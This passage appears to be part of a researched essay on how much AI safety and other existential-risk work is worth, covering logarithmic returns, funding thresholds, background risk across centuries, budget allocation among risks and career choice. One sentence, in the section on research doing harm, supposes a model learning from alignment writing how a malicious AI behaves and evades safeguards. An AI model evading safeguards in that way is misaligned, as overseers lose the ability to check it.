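Alignment may consist of many smaller problems, and solving each one would remove some of the danger. A model that treats alignment as either solved or unsolved leaves out this partial progress. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that the benefits from a field of separate problems also grow with the logarithm of the resources, and finds support for this in drug approvals and the history of research. If so, each doubling of effort produces a similar amount of progress, rather than just a similar chance of complete success as in the earlier model.

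Partial progress can also add up across Christiano's saving throws, the several ways people might still avoid disaster. Even a failed search for a solution can help. A convincing proof that no method would work could persuade people not to build the dangerous systems, whereas a vague suspicion probably wouldn't.

Whichever model is right, a new researcher will normally add less than the average researcher already in the field. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objected that its estimate divided the whole field's impact by the number of researchers. The commenter thought 500 researchers would have much more than half of 1,000 researchers' chance of averting disaster.

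The size of the field then matters a great deal. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms, reductions of one in a million in the risk of existential catastrophe. Assuming that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns, it estimates that one additional career averts 49 microdooms, almost exactly Christiano's 1 in 20,000. But a logarithmic curve with these assumptions gives about 50 microdooms only if the field has 350 people, and about 16 if it has 1,100.

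*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, an estimate from 2026, puts the number of researchers at about 1,100. Together they could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on how useful today's research will be against future systems. The average researcher would then reduce it by 1 in 3.7 million or by 1 in 37,000. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also from 2026, has an even wider range. In its low case, the field has a 1 percent chance of reducing the risk by 1 percent. In its middle case, the field has a 50 percent chance of reducing it by 5 percent, which is 250 times as much in expectation. Disagreements about AI's loss share are small by comparison, since few people who worry about AI would put it below 1 percent.

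A chance that research increases the risk lowers its expected value more than an equal chance that it has no effect. A participant in the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* suggested a 90 percent chance that doubling the staff reduces the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it increases the risk by 10 percent. The expected reduction is then 8 percent, compared with 10 percent if the reduction were certain. The same discussion cites default settings from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, for a small project on misalignment. These give a 96.4 percent chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70 percent chance that it is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the possibility of harm cancels 43 percent of the expected benefit.

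Research can do harm in ways that are hard to foresee. Shah recalled in the 2025 interview that some people used to favour training AI on more writing about alignment, so that it could help with the research. Now many would rather remove it, because it may teach a model how a malicious AI behaves and how to evade the safeguards. Work on safety can also draw attention to how powerful AI may become. Sempere notes that the rationality community, an online movement closely connected with AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted less scrupulous imitators. He is therefore unsure whether the AI safety community has done more good than harm. If research on a problem does more harm than good, adding people to it makes things worse, however large the problem's loss share is.

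### What a funder can estimate

A foundation has to decide what to fund even though it can't know any of these numbers. Sempere's 2026 article on funding thresholds compares ten ways of estimating a project's value, including randomized trials and Shapley values, which he considers impossible in practice. Natural experiments are unlikely to be available, though one could compare people who barely got into a training programme with those who just missed a place.

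He fully recommends two of the feasible methods. One is to estimate intermediate results such as research insights, mentoring and contact with policymakers. The other is to check whether a project is clearly good or bad enough to settle the decision. He gives a "maybe" to estimating the reduction in existential risk directly and to asking people how much they value one project relative to another. He considers expert intuition useful in moderation but rejects scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

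For the checks, he calculated how much funders should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point).

| Cost per basis point | Basis for the threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $5.4 million | Donors could eliminate all existential risk with the money they have, which he puts at $3–15 billion | Fund enthusiastically |
| Below about $27 million (median estimate) | Technical AI safety research reduces risk at this price | Fund, depending on the donor's preferences |
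| Above about $3 billion | Even a project employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years could not eliminate a certain catastrophe at this price | Don't fund |

Some earlier figures were much higher. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, once valued a basis point at $20 billion, but Sempere thinks that number was meant for comparing existential risk with global health. When choosing among projects that reduce existential risk, the price of the best alternative matters more than the value of saving the world. He compares this to buying headphones, which are worth at least $6,000 to him, though he would be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

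Christiano's figure of 1 in 20,000 is half a basis point, if we treat the lost value as existential risk. At Sempere's assumed cost of $70,000 to $150,000 a year, a 20-year career costs $1.4 million to $3 million, so a full basis point costs about $3 million to $6 million. That is close to the threshold for enthusiastic funding and roughly a fifth to a tenth of the median for technical safety research.

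The gap comes mainly from different views of what researchers can achieve. Sempere assumes that the whole field lowers existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, while Christiano's thousand people lower it by 5. SoGive, which commissioned the article, suspected that Sempere's range was too low. At the bottom of that range, lowering existential risk by a basis point could cost more than $1 billion, even if misaligned AI were by far its largest source.

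## How the remaining risks change the value of solving one

The benefit of solving a problem also depends on the dangers that would remain. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a pandemic kills everyone in 2030 and, if humanity survives that, a 99 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2040. The chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99 percent. Preventing the pandemic would raise it to 1 percent, a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point. If AI posed no danger, preventing the same pandemic would raise the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, a gain of one percentage point.

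The danger from AI makes the point gain a hundred times smaller, but the pandemic's loss share is 1 percent in both cases. A loss share compares the future with the solved world, and here the solved world will almost certainly end in 2040. Multiplying the share by the value of the solved world gives the gain. That value depends on background risk, which is all the existential risk that remains after people solve the problem.

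In this example, effort does far more good against the larger danger. Lowering AI risk from 99 to 98 percent would double the chance of survival, from 0.99 to 1.98 percent. That gain is 99 times as large as the gain from preventing the pandemic altogether.

If AI is the problem to solve, the background risk may be much smaller. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) counts pandemics, nuclear winter, asteroids, gamma ray bursts and supervolcanoes as background risk, and puts the risk from misaligned AI several orders of magnitude higher. The difference is much smaller in Ord's table, where AI risk is 10 percent and the other risks add up to about 9 percent. If these risks are independent, the others reduce the gain from solving alignment only from 10 percentage points to 9.1. But his table covers only a hundred years, and the background also includes dangers in later centuries.

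### The same risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk usually weaken the case for reducing it. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

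V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose a project reduces the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus V for the later ones, which together come to v/r. The project's value is therefore

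f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's existential risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk per century gives the project more to prevent, but it also makes the future shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

In this model, however, the loss share of this century's dangers is r. Removing them would raise the value of the future from 4 centuries to 5 if the risk is 20 percent, and from 99 to 100 if it is 1 percent. The gain is one century in both cases, even though the loss share is twenty times as large in the first.

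If a project reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20 percent.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. People care less about later benefits partly because they may not live to enjoy them. Having children can make up for some of this, since parents also care about what their descendants will enjoy, but it can't make up for the risk that everyone dies. A family line of constant size discounts the future at a rate equal to the extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. They offer this as one reason humanity spends so little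 on prevention, besides the simpler one that people dismiss dangers that have never struck. In Thorstad's model, their conclusion holds for removing a fixed number of percentage points of risk but not for removing a fixed fraction, where the two effects cancel.

Thorstad checks whether more generous assumptions would restore the case for reducing risk. If each century is more valuable than the one before, the future is worth more, but if risk stays high, humanity is still unlikely to survive to see much of it. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

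| Risk per century | Every century equally valuable | The nth century is n times as valuable | The nth century is n² times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Lasting effects don't help much either. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20 percent per century, reducing the risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth five ninths of a century. Reducing it by nine tenths in every century is worth 45 centuries, which would be an extraordinary achievement but is still far below the astronomical figures people often quote for preventing extinction.

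These results matter most for comparing existential risk with other causes, such as global poverty. They matter less for choosing between two projects that both reduce this century's risk, because the prospects of later centuries multiply the value of both by the same factor.

### Other dangers in a biosecurity estimate

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much background risk can change a published estimate. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its present level. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next million years, so extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life. This figure leaves out every other way humanity might die out in that time.

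Thorstad divides the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a remainder n. If the programme works in every century, it lowers the total from b + n to 0.99b + n, and the expected number of years of life it adds is

10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b)).

When b is small compared with r, this benefit is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the total risk. The table uses one of the three estimates of b in the 2017 study, between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century.

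| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, no other risks | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, programme works in every century | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, programme works in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, programme works only in this century | $1,800–5,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, programme works only in this century | $35,000–100,000 |

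For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. Biosecurity looks more cost-effective than those programmes if total risk is 1 percent and its effects are permanent, but much less cost-effective on the other revised assumptions. By this calculation, the case for spending more on biosecurity is stronger if most of the other risks are small, though its supporters usually stress how much danger humanity is in.

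The result is just as sensitive to the biological risk. If Ord's estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for total risk applied to every century, the programme would cost about $21 per year of life if it worked in every century and about $125 if it worked only in this one. Total risk is almost as high as in Thorstad's pessimistic case, but pandemics make up a fifth of it instead of less than a thousandth. High risk from other problems is a much weaker argument against working on a problem that makes up a large part of the total.

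### If the danger passes

Ord does not expect the risk to stay at 1 in 6 forever. He and other pessimists believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. They expect the risk to fall to a low level once people learn. If they are right, preventing extinction now would preserve a very long future.

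*High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, accepts that this would restore the case for reducing risk under certain conditions. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, each with a risk of r, and let V_safe be the value of the future once the danger has passed. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe.

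The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than one century. The second term is the chance that the project saves humanity this century and that humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, multiplied by the value of the safe future. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent.

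| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

For solving one risk to be worth a great deal, the overall danger has to pass soon and leave very little risk behind. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive. The first has a 64 percent chance of living until Monday and should spend a great deal to improve that chance. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

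The formula also shows when pessimism about risk strengthens the case for reducing it. If the safe future is valuable enough for the last part of the formula to dominate, the value of removing a fixed fraction of the risk rises with r until r reaches 1/N, and then falls. The peak is at 50 percent per century if there are two dangerous centuries, and at 10 percent if there are ten. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, a slightly higher risk would therefore strengthen the case if the danger lasts for fewer than six centuries, and weaken it if the danger lasts longer.

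Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon and so far. Pessimists think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and later technologies will be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, if all countries united and acted in everyone's interest, their government would care about less than seven times as many people as India's or China's does now, since each of those countries contains more than 15 percent of the world's population. Thorstad allows for as much as a twentyfold increase in concern, but thinks risk would have to fall by far more than this could explain.

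Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that people should spend an increasing share of their income on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In his model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but makes three objections. First, danger in the model comes from consumption, but pessimists worry most about dangers from technology. Second, safety research can also create danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Third, the model assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, but pessimists complain that societies spend far too little on safety.

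Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to devastate two planets at once. But Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. Settlements would do much less against misaligned AI or a deliberately spread disease.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by managing the other risks for humanity. This omission matters a lot when the problem is alignment. Suppose the risk would otherwise stay at 20 percent per century, but solving alignment also gives people AI that keeps later risk down to 0.1 percent. If humanity survived this century, it would then last about a thousand more centuries on average instead of four. Almost all of the benefit would come from this reduction in later risk, which preventing a pandemic would not provide.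 *The Economics of p(doom)* is more cautious, noting that advanced AI might raise the other risks instead.

Humanity may also face more than one dangerous period. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends Ord's model to 20 scenarios, some of which contain several "Great Filters", periods of unusually high existential risk. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. If humanity had to pass three more periods, each lasting two centuries with a 20 percent risk per century, its chance of surviving all three would be 0.64³, or 26 percent, and the value of surviving the present one would shrink accordingly. Rethink Priorities finds that preventing extinction is enormously valuable only in some scenarios, and that the value depends heavily on how long a reduction in risk lasts.

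Nobody has good evidence about existential risk a thousand years from now. Thorstad shows that much of the usual case for preventing extinction depends on the belief that the risk will fall, though his argument does not prove that it will stay high. Anyone who claims that the risk is high this century and that the future has astronomical value needs a reason to expect the risk to fall.

### Dividing a budget among several risks

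Background risk within the same century affects which danger to work on. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. Let s be the chance of surviving a given risk without further spending, let a be the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and let x be the fraction of the budget that goes to it. Humanity has to survive every risk, so the quantity to maximize is a product:

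(s₁ + a₁x₁) × (s₂ + a₂x₂) × (s₃ + a₃x₃) × …

Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. The budget could raise either the 4 percent to 9 or the 40 percent to 80. The first option is better, even though it adds 5 points rather than 40, because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, to 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6 percent. The second only doubles it, to 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 percent.

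The best division of the budget depends on the ratio s/a for each risk. A low ratio means that the budget can make a large proportional improvement, so money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. That ratio rises as survival becomes more likely. Once it equals the next lowest, spending should be divided between the two risks so that their ratios stay equal. In the example, the ratios start at 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1. The best plan spends 60 percent of the budget on the first risk and 40 percent on the second. This raises the two chances of survival to 7 and 56 percent and both ratios to 1.4. The total chance of survival is then 3.92 percent, higher than if the whole budget went to either risk.

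Elga and his colleagues then tested whether people divide money in this way. In all, 2,072 people in the United States completed one of their online experiments. In the first, 783 people played the director of an organization with $100 million to spend on three risks. For each risk, they saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would lower it. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120.

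People spread the money too evenly across the three risks. Entropy measures this spread and is 0 if one risk receives everything and about 1.10 if all three receive the same amount. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while people's allocations averaged 1.03, close to an equal split.

People also paid too little attention to low chances of survival. In a simple rule fitted to both their choices and the best allocations, they gave the effect of spending about 80 percent of the weight it should have had, but the chance of survival only about a quarter. They seem to have followed a rough rule of thumb. If they had mistakenly added the survival chances instead of multiplying them, they would have put the whole budget where it raised a single chance the most, and they didn't do this either.

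Better explanations did not bring people's allocations closer to the best ones. In a second experiment, 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another 492 also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply the chance of avoiding it, which is nearly the information they needed. In the group that saw this factor, 59 percent of those who signed up failed an attention test, compared with 35 percent in the first experiment, so the extra number may have confused more people than it helped.

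Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers offer decision makers a few complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total existential risk, instead of presenting each project with its own reduction in risk. This would spare decision makers the multiplication, but someone would still have to estimate every risk and how far spending would reduce it.

The participants were members of the public, not officials or foundation staff, and the experiments assumed that every dollar spent on a risk reduces it by the same amount. In reality, the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth million, which is a good reason to spread money around. People may have carried that habit over from everyday life, even though it didn't apply in the experiments. That could explain why they spread the money evenly, but it is a weaker excuse for neglecting the risks that humanity was least likely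 to survive.

### How large the risks have to be

The problems in the experiments gave humanity an extremely low chance of survival. In an online discussion with Elga, Vasco Grilo calculated that this chance was less than 0.08 percent at the start of one example, where the disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent. He thinks the real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100 percent. In that case, reductions in different risks can be added together, and the best project is the one that removes the most risk per dollar. He considered this method accurate enough as long as every risk is at most 10 percent, and was confident that real risks are that low.

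Elga answered by comparing two risks. If the chances of surviving them are s₁ and s₂, increasing the first by a small amount x raises the chance of surviving both by x × s₂, and increasing the second by x raises it by x × s₁. The first improvement is therefore s₂/s₁ times as valuable as the second. Improving the lower chance is worth 10 percent more if the chances are 90 and 99 percent, and about 24 percent more if they are 80 and 99 percent. He agreed with Grilo that the difference is modest when every chance of survival is above 90 percent.

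As Elga acknowledged, Ord had already made this point about small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Ord's estimates are near the edge of the range where it holds. With a risk of 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 7 percent more (0.967/0.9) than cutting the pandemic risk by the same amount. That difference is trivial compared with the possible error in each estimate, which Ord warns could be wrong by a factor of three.

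But many people who work on AI put the risk well above 10 percent. If the risk from AI were 50 percent and the risk from pandemics still 1 in 30, reducing AI risk by one percentage point would be worth 1.9 times as much as reducing pandemic risk by the same amount. If the risk from AI were 90 percent, it would be worth 9.7 times as much. Grilo's shortcut works for someone who shares his optimism, but not for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

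### When people survive the catastrophe

In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) give a different reason why people can't judge large dangers one at a time. They consider disasters such as nuclear terrorism, epidemics and extreme climate change, which make people much poorer but leave survivors. They show that averting each disaster can pass a cost-benefit test by itself even though averting all of them would be a mistake.

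In the simplest case, two disasters will certainly happen at some later date unless people pay to avert them, and each would halve consumption. People would be willing to give up 40 percent of their consumption, now and later, to avert one disaster, and 60 percent to avert both. Averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, less than the 40 percent people would give up for it, so each project seems worthwhile.

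The results, on a scale of welfare where numbers closer to zero are better, are:

- avert neither: −5
- avert one: −4.62
- avert both: −4.73.

Averting both is better than doing nothing, but averting exactly one is better still, because each sacrifice makes people poorer and the next one hurts more. After giving up 40 percent of their consumption for the first project, people would give up only (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 33 percent, of what remained for the second, which is less than its cost of 35 percent.

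The best set of disasters to avert can even exclude the worst one. Martin and Pindyck describe one large disaster that people would give up half their consumption to avert, and two smaller ones that they would each give up three eighths to avert. Averting the large one costs a third of consumption, and averting each of the others costs a fifth. If people could avert only one disaster, they should choose the large one, and averting all three would be better than that. But the best plan is to avert only the two smaller ones. Starting with the most serious disaster and working down the list would miss the best plan.

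Unlike in the survival model, background risk here makes averting a disaster more valuable. People would give up 33 percent of their consumption to avert a disaster if it were the only one, and 40 percent if there were a second. The second disaster would leave people poor, and poor people suffer more from losing a given amount. In the survival model, the second disaster would leave nobody to benefit from preventing the first, so the risk of it makes prevention less worthwhile.

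Solving one problem can make solving another more or less valuable, depending on the harm they threaten. Preventing a pandemic makes solving alignment more valuable if both threaten extinction, because more people will be alive to benefit. But if both would only reduce consumption, averting one makes averting the other less urgent, because people will be richer when it comes.

The economic result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Martin and Pindyck use a standard measure of this, risk aversion, which they set at 2 in their simplest case. At higher values, it is best to avert fewer disasters. At exactly 1, the interaction disappears and the ordinary rule works, so it is best to avert every disaster for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. Most economists use values of 2 or more.

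The survival model applies to extinction, and the economic model applies to disasters such as a terrorist attack that destroys several cities. Either model could apply to a nuclear war. If the war would kill everyone, preventing it may be worth less because of the danger from AI, but if it would leave poor survivors, preventing it may be worth more because of the danger of another disaster.

### Choosing a career when the risks are uncertain

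The survival model also applies to one person's choice of work. In *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, Jonas Moss considers someone who could spend a career on AI, biological risks or asteroids. He gives these dangers independent probabilities of 90, 10 and 1 percent and asks which career would most raise the chance of surviving all three.

If p is the probability of a danger and d the amount by which a career would lower it, the best choice is the danger with the highest value of

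d / (1 − p).

This inverts the rule of Elga and colleagues, since 1 − p is the chance of survival. In Moss's example, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving AI and a 90 percent chance of surviving biological risks. Before choosing to work on biological risk, a person would therefore have to be able to reduce it by at least nine times as many percentage points as AI risk.

Suppose a career would lower the risk from AI by 2 in 10 million, or the risk from either biology or asteroids by 10 in 10 million. AI seems the worst choice by a factor of five if we compare only these reductions. Dividing each reduction by the chance of surviving that risk gives 20 for AI, 11.1 for biology and 10.1 for asteroids, so AI is the best choice. If the risk from AI were only 10 percent, its figure would fall to 2.2 and the person should work on biological risks instead.

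Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but Moss shows that under certain conditions the rule still works if we replace p and d with their expected values. For example, someone who thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent can treat it as 50 percent. Uncertainty about one danger has to be independent of uncertainty about the others, but a danger's size can affect how much a career would reduce it.

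A reader doubted that the risks are independent, because some uncertainties affect many of them at once, such as whether civilization could recover from a collapse. Moss replied that independence will often be a fair assumption, since uncertainty about AI probably has little to do with uncertainty about pandemics. The reader's objection seems stronger, because governments that handle one technology badly are likely to handle others badly too, and AI may help people design dangerous viruses.

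The mistake can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, the risk is 10 percent from AI and 1 percent from pandemics. In a careless world, it is 90 percent from AI and 50 percent from pandemics. Suppose also that a career removes a hundredth of the risk it addresses. Moss's rule, applied to the average risks, makes a career in AI about three times as valuable as one in pandemic prevention. Calculating each career's value in each world and then averaging makes it about nine times as valuable. The results differ because pandemics are most dangerous in the careless world, where AI would probably kill the people saved from a pandemic.
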